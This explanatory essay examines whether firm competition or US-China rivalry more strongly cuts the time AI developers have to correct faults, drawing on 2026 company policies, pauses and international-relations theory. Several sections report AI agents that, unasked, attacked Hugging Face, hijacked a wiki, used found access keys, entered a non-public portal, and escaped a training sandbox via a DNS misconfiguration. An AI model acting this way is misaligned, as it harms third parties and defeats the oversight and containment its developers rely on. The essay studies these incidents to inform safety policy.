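# Rivalry between states and competition between firms as pressures on the time available to correct AI mistakes

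## Correction time and the two kinds of competition that can shorten it

AI developers make their systems safer largely by finding faults, fixing them and testing again. This takes time, and competition can leave too little of it. AI firms compete for customers and capital. States, above all the United States and China, compete for security and power, and their governments increasingly regard AI as a source of both.

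In 2026 the subject moved from theory into company policy. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading US developers, each held back training or a release on safety grounds, then proposed standards that would also apply to competitors. Whether such measures can work depends partly on the source of the pressure to move quickly, which researchers and executives disagree about.

### Safety iteration and correction time

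A *safety iteration* is one round of finding a fault in an AI system, fixing it and testing the fix. *Correction time* is the time available for such rounds before a developer deploys the system or a more capable one replaces it. Replacement limits this time because the new system can have faults of its own, and engineers who are still repairing the old system have to start on the new one.

A serious fault may take several rounds to correct, partly because the first test can miss it. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari reported on a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A model can answer properly at first, then give harmful information once a user has gradually changed the context or reworded the request several times. Testers who ask one question at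 a time will miss this fault, and nobody can begin to repair it until someone thinks of a longer test.

The repair also needs testing, and the conditions change as a model approaches release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, in which models run inside sandboxes (computing environments closed off from the outside); internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work; and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to advance. During training, OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend). It relies more on alignment once the model has wider access, so a safeguard that was good enough at one stage may be too weak at the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that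 developers should need structured safety documentation to continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Under that standard, correction time would begin to matter well before a developer sets a release date.

Two incidents at OpenAI show how one round of diagnosis and repair can lead to another. In July 2026 a swarm of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, stresses in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody had asked the agents to attack their targets. OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxes alone, and it restructured its research systems to add further layers of isolation. On 20 September, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration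 in DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. This breach needed its own diagnosis and repair. OpenAI says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, but the length of the stop does not show how long a complete repair would take.

Suppose, for illustration, that each round takes 15 days and removes half of the remaining faults. After *n* rounds, (1/2)ⁿ of the original faults remain. A developer with 90 days completes six rounds and leaves 1/64 of the faults, or about 1.6%. With 30 days, it completes two rounds and leaves 25%. Cutting the time by two thirds therefore leaves sixteen times as many faults.

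Real rounds are less regular than this. Easy faults tend to be fixed first, so later rounds may remove a smaller share, and a fix can introduce a new fault. Some faults also go undetected however often the testers repeat the tests. If the tests cannot reveal one fault in ten, which is another invented figure, six rounds leave about 11% of the original faults and two rounds leave about 33%. Extra time alone cannot bring the figure below 10%, but better tests would lower that limit. Faster rounds can also replace a longer schedule. At five days each, six rounds would take 30 days.

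Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and so offered little to study. He now believes that an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This is the judgement of the head of a company with a stake in the matter, and no experiment supports the figure. His reasoning explains why he began to ask for time only when the faults became visible.

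### Commercial competition and state rivalry

*Commercial competition* and *state rivalry* can both make a developer hurry. They differ in who competes, what they compete for, what happens to the loser, and who could make the competitors slow down.

| | Commercial competition | State rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Who competes | Firms, here mainly frontier developers, which build the most capable AI systems of their day | States, above all the United States and China |
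| For what | Customers, capital, staff and standing | Security, power and influence |
| What losing means | Lost revenue and staff; at worst, bankruptcy or a takeover | Dependence on a stronger rival; at worst, coercion or military defeat |
| Who can impose rules | Governments, through laws, regulators and courts | Nobody; states can only agree to bind themselves |

The bottom row has the largest practical consequences. A US firm that fears a less careful US competitor can ask Congress for a rule that binds them both, and in November 2026 Amodei did so. The US and Chinese governments have no such body to turn to. Scholars of international relations call this absence of any authority able to bind states *anarchy*. The term does not mean disorder, since states under anarchy still trade with one another, sign treaties and keep many of them. But no court or police force can reliably compel a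 powerful state to keep a promise, so each state has to consider what will happen if the other breaks its word.

Anarchy can create a *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. For instance, a government might speed up work on AI that finds weaknesses in computer networks because it wants to repair its own. The same system could find weaknesses in a foreign network. A rival government cannot be sure which use the first intends, so it speeds up its own programme. Both then have less time to correct what they build, even if neither wanted a race.

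Firms face a milder version of the same problem. The critical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a warning in the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". But commercial competition can also encourage firms to act responsibly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reports that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He gives no figures, and he accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

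### Four ways to lose correction time

Competition most directly reduces testing before release. In a lawsuit described in IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's internal culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and that 80 incidents showed a loss of control. A firm that resists this pressure can lose ground to its competitors. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Governments can also press firms to move quickly. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* reports that President Trump told AI leaders that US laboratories must not slow down, because "whoever wins AI, wins".

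A developer that tests every model at full length can also lose time through a *faster succession of models*. NDTV, drawing on a count by Nikkei, reports that ten leading Chinese firms launched 16 models in September 2026, and it puts launches and updates by the major US laboratories that month at 10 to 12 or more. The US count includes variants of existing models, so the totals are weak evidence of how far capability advanced. Better evidence comes from a review of Anthropic's internal data by METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI systems. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI.

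Amodei proposes a compulsory wait. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese-language report, a markedly more capable model would not be allowed to help improve future frontier models for an initial period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days. On the invented figures above, 60 to 90 days would allow four to six rounds, and 14 days not quite one. Amodei claims only that the shorter wait would prevent a new model from starting work on its successor as soon as its own training ends. Alignment and security research is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies.

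Secrecy, some of it commercial, can keep away outside testers who might have found a fault that the developer missed. In November OpenAI let four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, examine its models and safeguards. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Other researchers may therefore see only part of the evidence, even though the assessors get a good deal of access.

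National security adds a different kind of secrecy. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. A US official justified the request by saying "they're American companies", a remark repeated in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

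The request threatened a second, independent check before release, though it left in place the US review, which is also a test by outsiders. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Mint treats that omission as compliance with the White House. Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations, so its motive is unclear.

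Finally, either pressure can raise the *accepted risk*, the probability of serious harm that a decision-maker will tolerate in exchange for speed. The time available may not change. In the invented example, a developer willing to release with a quarter of the faults still present would stop after 30 days even if it had 90. A firm close to bankruptcy might make that choice, and so might a government that expects a rival's victory to be worse than an accident. Outsiders can rarely observe accepted risk directly, so they have to infer it from what firms and governments do, but an early release could also come from overconfidence in the tests.

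### Where the two pressures meet

By late 2026 the main US frontier developers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Their Chinese counterparts included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, Tencent and Xiaomi. The firms compete for users, partly through open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can obtain and run. Their governments, the Trump administration and China's party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese government as one system of rule), also treat them as national assets. China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. The US government blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

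In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman look at AI development from commercial, national and human perspectives, which they say overlap. They write that competition gives people choice, and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. A dispute over copying can also involve both kinds of competition. NDTV notes that US laboratories and officials have accused Chinese firms of distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. For a laboratory, this is a loss of commercial advantage, and officials can also see it as a loss of national advantage.

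Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is even harder to assign to either state rivalry or competition between firms alone. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The security work includes protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, from theft. Either a competitor or a foreign state might want to steal them. He called six weeks substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a US competitor would usually catch up before a Chinese one.

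Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. The rise may not mean that investors expected the delay to cost the company little, because an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close and funds that track them had to buy it, as the blog Tech Trenches points out. The blog also says that nobody outside the company can check the original start date.

### The question in dispute

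People disagree about which pressure takes away more correction time and which is easier to relieve. The pressure that takes away more time may not be the easier one to relieve, since governments have authority over firms but no one has similar authority over governments. Some see competition between firms as the main pressure, because each firm's racing induces others to race. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, says this of Anthropic in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Others see rivalry between states as the main pressure. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. A third group, including Amodei, thinks a national lead over rivals makes correction time possible.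 They want the leading country to protect its lead while its developers slow down enough to use it.

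## The view that competition between firms is the main pressure

In the United States, company executives decide when a frontier model starts training and when the public can use it. The federal government has intervened over who may receive a model, but it has not set the schedule. Because executives control the schedule, people who see commercial competition as the main pressure focus on the rival those executives fear most. They say it is another American company, which could take a large customer or a senior researcher next month.

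A Chinese developer is further behind and may be less able to take those customers. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) argues that the US and its allies would not simply switch to Chinese suppliers even if Chinese AI became better. That claim is probably too strong for open-weight models, which a US company can run on its own computers. Those who see competition between firms as the main pressure add that much of the talk about a race between states comes from the firms, which often gain from it.

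### How close the rivals are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and records which model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus. Each led for less than 100 days, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

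The seven-week figure understates how long a firm can expect to stay ahead, because the lead did not always pass to another company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, so the company stayed in front for 194 days. Epoch also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

The gap between the leader and the runner-up is better evidence of pressure. In Epoch's table, GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, scores 161.3, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released 47 days later, scores 161.0. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the two were roughly level.

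Chinese models have been further behind. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that they had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Its June 2026 table shows a similar gap, with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, from May, scoring just below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous November. On these figures, as on Amodei's, a leading US developer that stopped for 90 days could easily lose first place to another US firm while staying ahead of every Chinese one.

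The frequent changes in the lead show that a firm that waits could fall behind, but they do not show that any firm cut its testing as a result. The lead could also change hands often if all the firms were improving quickly. The evidence on testing comes from the companies' policies and from people who did the tests.

### What the companies' policies allow

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, ties the safeguards a model must have to the model's dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version added a clause under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has actually changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective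 than the competitor's.

The reasoning about marginal risk is that withholding a dangerous system prevents less harm once a similar one is available to anyone. But if several developers reason this way, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective rules out matching the least careful developer, though OpenAI could still lower its standard most of the way to that level. The clause permits OpenAI to do this but is not evidence that it has. The clause also covers any frontier developer, in San Francisco or Hangzhou, so it fits the view that states are the main pressure almost as well.

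Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes a pause hardest to justify when the race is closest, and because the leading US firms are often only weeks apart, Anthropic will seldom have such a lead.

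The company was more cautious that month than its new policy required, since it had begun to hold back Mythos. A written policy is therefore a weaker guide to how much risk a company accepts than it might appear. Still, one advantage of the old pledge was that outsiders could point to it if the company failed to pause.

The most direct evidence of lost correction time is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI, under competitive pressure, had cut safety testing of its newest models from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A test lasting a few days would miss such capabilities unless testers had become much faster. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That may be partly true, and the critics were anonymous, so the report is stronger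 evidence that testing became shorter than that it became worse.

### Whether the race between states is a story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the idea of a race between states is largely invented. He concluded that the story of China racing the US to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and to the lasting dominance it would bring, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). This claim is narrower than the word "fiction" suggests, since the two countries can compete over chips, exports and weapons without both trying to build superintelligence first.

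*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025) makes a related argument. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that at least matches people on most cognitive tasks.

US companies have used the China argument for almost a decade, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that limits on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026),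 an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses frequently invoked competition and hostility between countries.

In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have directly affected the time available to correct mistakes by requiring companies to test powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". It used rivalry between states to oppose a rule that would have bound all the competing companies at once. We would expect a company to want such a rule if it was hurrying only because its competitors were.

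The firms made the argument again in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition". The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's comments, at least one in support of every policy proposal. These included faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also gives copyright as its example of a rule that AI companies resist by citing the race. In July the White House published the plan under the title "Winning the Race".

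An argument can be useful to the person who makes it and still be true. Transformer accepts that some of the people who warn about China sincerely believe it, but also shows that firms draw opposite conclusions from the same premise. Anthropic wants tighter limits on exports of advanced chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls export controls "misguided" and maintains that America wins by sharing its technology. Each company may be sincere, but the China argument alone cannot explain their positions. Transformer's article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent support for him. Transformer also discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

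A separate argument is that winning the race would not be worth the risk. Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the space race ended when one side reached the Moon, whereas military AI has no comparable end point. A leader's discoveries also spread quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Rivals can also copy a model more directly. Anthropic says that three Chinese firms used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. If rivals can copy most of each advance, a country that cuts testing time to move faster gains only a brief lead.

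Arbel and Tokson discuss two difficulties for this argument. The first is that some leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. They answer that those leads depend on factories and practical manufacturing skill, while AI methods spread through papers, public access to models and staff who change jobs. The second is that AI able to improve itself might turn a small lead into a large one. They doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. METR's later finding that AI had helped Anthropic to improve its models faster weakens that answer, but METR measured the pace within one company, which is weak evidence that a national lead would last.

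Arbel and Tokson only partly support the view that commercial competition is the main pressure. They think that if AI development were not framed as a race between states, ordinary competition would continue but developers would take more care, if only to avoid liability. They write that the race can be either a real pressure on the laboratories or a "convenient alibi" for those that neglect safety. A truce between Washington and Beijing would gain some time if the pressure is real, but if the race is an alibi, the firms would be in as much of a hurry as before.

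A false story about a race between states can also become true if states act on it. Arbel and Tokson warn that US investment made in the name of a race can set off a security dilemma with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. So even if the claim that firms invented the race is correct for 2017 or 2025, it does not establish how much pressure the rivalry exerts today.

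### What the pauses of 2026 reveal

Two of the leading firms stopped training in 2026, which they would not have done if commercial competition ruled out restraint. The attack on Hugging Face was the best known of a series of incidents. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists others from the same summer. OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki and used it as a message board, downloaded US census data with access keys they had found online, and entered a non-public portal for Australian Medicare statistics. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured security tests.

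| 2026 | What the company held back | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: release of Mythos | The model could find software vulnerabilities by itself |
| August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic: higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Breaches during security tests |
| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model in training reached the internet |
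| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Internal tests |
| November | Anthropic: start of training its next model, by at least six weeks | Work on security and alignment |

Three of the six measures followed a breach, and two others are harder to classify. According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before public release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. But the testers knew what to look for partly because earlier agents had broken into other people's systems. Anthropic's November delay came before the model existed but after a summer of incidents. Only the Mythos decision clearly began before the incidents.

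These measures may have been easier to take because both companies were in difficulty in August, so neither could take full advantage of the other's pause. The incidents also made it riskier to carry on. The victim of a break-in can sue, and a prosecutor or regulator may get involved, as OpenAI has found in California. Companies deciding whether to give an agent access to their networks will want to know that it stays where it should. Fear of a lawsuit and fear for the public would both lead an executive to stop a training run, so outsiders cannot easily tell which was the reason.

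The pauses may also have caused less delay than they seemed to. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. He suggests, but does not show, that a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks and been just as fast overall. If he is right, a firm that skips a round of safety iteration to save 15 days could lose more than that later, so even a purely commercial firm would have reason to go slower. A firm would learn this mainly from an accident, which may be why so much of the restraint came afterwards.

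The pauses were also all much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei would like for alignment. Eleven days is less than a quarter of the median seven weeks that a model spent at the top of Epoch's index. Anthropic's six-week delay is nearly as long as that median, so it is a more serious test of how much delay the company can accept. The pauses show that the leading firms can give up weeks, at least once something has gone wrong, but they are no evidence that one firm could give up a year while its competitors continued.

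OpenAI's decision to stop training in September is also evidence against the idea that state rivalry controls decisions on this timescale. The company stopped although President Trump wanted US laboratories to keep going. A Chinese developer needed months to catch up. If fear of China had been the deciding factor, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to continue. This evidence is weaker for a pause of a year, which is longer than the average Chinese lag.

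Events since October fit the view that commercial competition limits how long one firm will wait alone. Anthropic adopted its six-week delay and its 14-day wait alone, but Amodei wants the longer wait to be a rule that also binds his competitors. A firm would behave this way if it could accept a delay of weeks by itself but expected to lose too much over months, or if it wanted regulation that its competitors would find harder to meet.

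### When buyers pay for safety

Competition need not reduce safety if customers will pay for safer systems. Arbel and Tokson note that users do not all choose the most intelligent system, because they also care about cost, speed and reliability. A bank that uses an agent to move money has good reason to prefer one that follows instructions, so a developer that wants the bank's business has a commercial reason to spend time on safety iteration. Abiri adds that clear rules can help business by reducing uncertainty for companies and investors. Much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental standards, so it supports this general point better than it supports any forecast about AI.

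Mythos is the best example of restraint that also benefited customers. Before the public release, Anthropic withheld the model from everyone except selected partners, who used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. This gave defenders some extra time before attackers could use it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the model's release. The timing suggests that AI caused much of the increase, though other tools may have contributed.

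However, buyers can only reward safety they notice. A customer soon finds out whether an agent makes mistakes in the accounts, but may never learn how it behaves when it detects no monitoring. Some dangers also fall on people who bought nothing. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a security evaluation, and the model that reached the internet in September was still in training, so neither was working for a customer. Customers could refuse to buy from OpenAI afterwards, but the harm came before any sale, and much of it fell on organisations such as the German wiki that had no contract under which to complain. If developers were liable to the people harmed, they would have a financial reason to prevent such accidents even when their customers did not ask for it.

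## The view that rivalry between states is the main pressure

People who see state rivalry as the main pressure argue from a difference in legal authority. A court can make a developer pay for harm because it has authority over both the developer and the people harmed, but no court has that authority over the United States and China. They accept that firms hurry one another, but say a government could end that race with a law. They think fear of falling behind another country is the main thing that discourages governments from passing one.

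Their argument has five premises:

1. Firms in one country share a government that can bind them all at once.
2. States have no such authority above them.
3. States fear an irreversible loss of security, so losing costs them more than losing a market costs a firm.
4. States can classify their failures, override lawsuits and absorb losses, so their errors come to light later.
5. States pass the pressure on to firms through contracts, subsidies and relaxed rules.

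Proponents of this view conclude that rivalry between states takes away more of the time available to correct AI mistakes than commercial competition does, and is harder to relieve. The lack of an authority above states would explain why their rivalry is hard to relieve, but it wouldn't show that the rivalry takes away more time, because a weak pressure can also be hard to relieve. How much time it takes away depends on how much states fear losing, how long they can hide mistakes and how far they push their firms.

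### Firms have a government above them and states do not

The contrast between firms and states goes back to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), he named three causes of quarrel among people with no power above them. They attack for gain out of competition, for safety out of distrust, and for reputation out of a desire for glory. Distrust matters most in a technology race because even people who only want to keep what they have may decide that striking first is safest when a neighbour might strike them.

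Hobbes also explained why one party will not hold back alone, since giving up a freedom that everyone else keeps merely exposes that party to attack. A US developer that adds 60 days of testing while its competitors add none is in a milder version of that position, though Congress could require all of them to add the 60 days. Hobbes wrote that mutual promises "are no Covenants" without such a power to enforce them.

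Thomas Hobbes thought that rulers always live without a common power above them, and he compared kings to gladiators who point their weapons and fix their eyes on one another. Kenneth Waltz, an American scholar of international relations, built a general theory on the same idea in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He described anarchy as a structure that forces each state to rely on itself, whatever kind of government it has. In a later article, he argued that even nuclear weapons had not changed this structure. By the same reasoning, advanced AI could transform how states defend themselves and still leave nobody to enforce a promise to develop it slowly.

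However, firms also compete across borders. Congress can require OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models, but it cannot make DeepSeek test a model that DeepSeek trains and uses in China. At most it can set conditions for selling that model in the United States. If US firms mainly fear one another, a US law would give them most of the time they want for correcting mistakes. If they mainly fear Chinese firms, only an agreement between governments would help, and the objection would support the view that rivalry between states is the main pressure.

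States lack a common authority, but people dispute how much harm this does. Hobbes thought it caused less misery than the absence of government among individuals, because rulers who arm against one another still protect their subjects' work. He also saw a reason to keep promises even without a sovereign, since allies will not knowingly accept someone who breaks them. States have kept many agreements. The United States and Britain have no authority above them, yet neither hurries its AI developers for fear of an attack by the other. The lack of a common authority makes a dangerous race possible, but it cannot explain why some states race and others do not.

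### How much a state fears losing

John Herz, a political scientist, named the security dilemma in 1950. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that states cooperate more readily when being exploited would do them little harm and when each expects the other to cooperate. He also argued that the dilemma weakens when defence has the advantage over attack and when a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one.

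Rival states cannot easily see each other's progress in AI, and the papers collected in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) disagree about what follows. Sarah Kreps points out that AI has no visible indicators such as missile counts, because progress lies in data, code and private computing clusters. She argues that states tend to assume the worst when they cannot see a rival's progress, and concludes that fast, visible progress may be safer than a long period of uncertainty. Her concern is war, though, and fast progress would leave developers less time to correct mistakes even if it made war less likely.

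Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is the danger. He expects competition to put a state that is much more cautious than others at an intolerable disadvantage. In the worst case, a government that believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might attack first.

A government can act on such a fear even when the fear is mistaken. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* recounts that US policymakers in the late 1950s came to believe the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. The United States was actually ahead, but the belief contributed to a build-up. Similarly, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that an AI arms race exists but warns that the perception of one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing.

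James Fearon, another contributor to the 2025 collection, doubts that losing an AI race would be as damaging as states fear. He does not expect AI to make a reliable first strike possible against a well-prepared nuclear power, or to provide a perfect defence against nuclear attack. Even a state with a huge economic and military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, the loser of a race between the United States and China might lose wealth and influence but could still deter an invasion. That would be a serious loss, but not the irreversible one on which the argument depends. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe, so Fearon's reasoning will slow a race only if they accept it.

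States may also be able to wait longer than firms. A company that runs out of money has to find a buyer or close. A government can tax and borrow, and Waltz observed in his 1979 book that few states die while many firms do. A state should therefore find it easier to pay for a year of extra testing, provided its rival does not use that year to overtake it.

The people who decide for a state have shorter horizons than the state does. A US president serves a four-year term and may want results within it. How much a state loses by waiting a year also depends on when the most powerful systems arrive. In 2025 Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A government that shared Kreps's assumption could spend a year on testing without losing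 much, while one that agreed with Brundage might think a year far too long.

### Who bears the harm

States fear losing a race, but they also suffer more than firms do from an accident. A firm can leave people outside the company to bear much of the harm, while a government has to deal with harm to its whole population. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, wrote that racing countries "risk endangering themselves just as much as their opponents". If governments recognise this, they have a reason for caution that firms lack.

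Suppose that skipping some tests raises the chance of winning a race by ten percentage points. Let *L* be what losing would cost the decision-maker and *A* the part of an accident's cost that the decision-maker would bear. Skipping the tests is worthwhile as long as the added probability of an accident stays below

*r* = 0.10 × *L* / *A*

Now suppose a firm would lose 10 units from defeat and a state would lose 100. An accident would do 200 units of harm, all of it inside the country, and the firm would bear 20 of them. The limit is 0.10 × 10/20 for the firm and 0.10 × 100/200 for the state, both of which equal 5%. The limits are the same because the state would lose ten times as much as the firm from either defeat or an accident.

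Small changes in the assumptions make the two limits differ again. If leaders think that defeat would mean a loss of 400 units, the state's limit rises to 20%. If a liability law makes the firm pay for the whole accident, the firm's limit falls to 0.5%. The figures are invented, but the calculation shows that the argument from fear is incomplete. States that have more to lose than firms will accept more risk only if their fear of losing is also greater in proportion to the harm they expect to bear.

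Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, gives reasons to think states will misjudge this balance. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for CNAS, he accepts the case for seeking military superiority but warns that it "is not synonymous with security". Superiority can deter attacks, but accidents can't be deterred. Rivals also tend to acquire a new technology soon after its invention, and they may spend less on safety. Each advance then puts more complex systems into more hands, and these systems interact in ways their builders did not plan. Danzig expects the US national security establishment to lose control of what it creates a number of times.

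Danzig thinks engineers should add safeguards during design, because regaining control of a technology after a military has come to depend on it is extremely difficult and may be impossible. He gives the insecurity of digital networks as an example. He doubts that requiring a human to approve a machine's actions will make up for weak design. If he is right, a military that rushes a system into service loses the time when its flaws are easiest to fix.

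Danzig also weakens the idea that states bear the harm they cause. A pathogen, computer virus or AI system that escapes by accident in one country can harm another. Part of the harm a government causes may therefore fall on foreigners, much as part of the harm a firm causes falls on people who never bought its product. Danzig concludes that the United States should help even its opponents control their technology.

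His evidence comes from nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems, and he concedes that nobody can reliably estimate the risks. The report makes a good case that military competition is dangerous but does not compare that danger with the danger from commercial competition. Firms also copy one another and add safeguards late.

### Failures that governments can hide

In 1948 a US Air Force B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians killed in the crash sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, claiming that the report would reveal military secrets, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *United States v. Reynolds*. When the report became public about half a century later, it described an engine fire and neglected maintenance but gave no details of the secret equipment. A private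 airline would probably have had to give its report to the widows.

The Air Force's own investigators wrote the report, so secrecy did not stop the Air Force from learning what had gone wrong. A government can correct faults it hides from the public, but it loses the pressure that outsiders would have applied, and other developers lose the chance to check for the same fault. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the people responsible do not want to find the fault or do not know how to.

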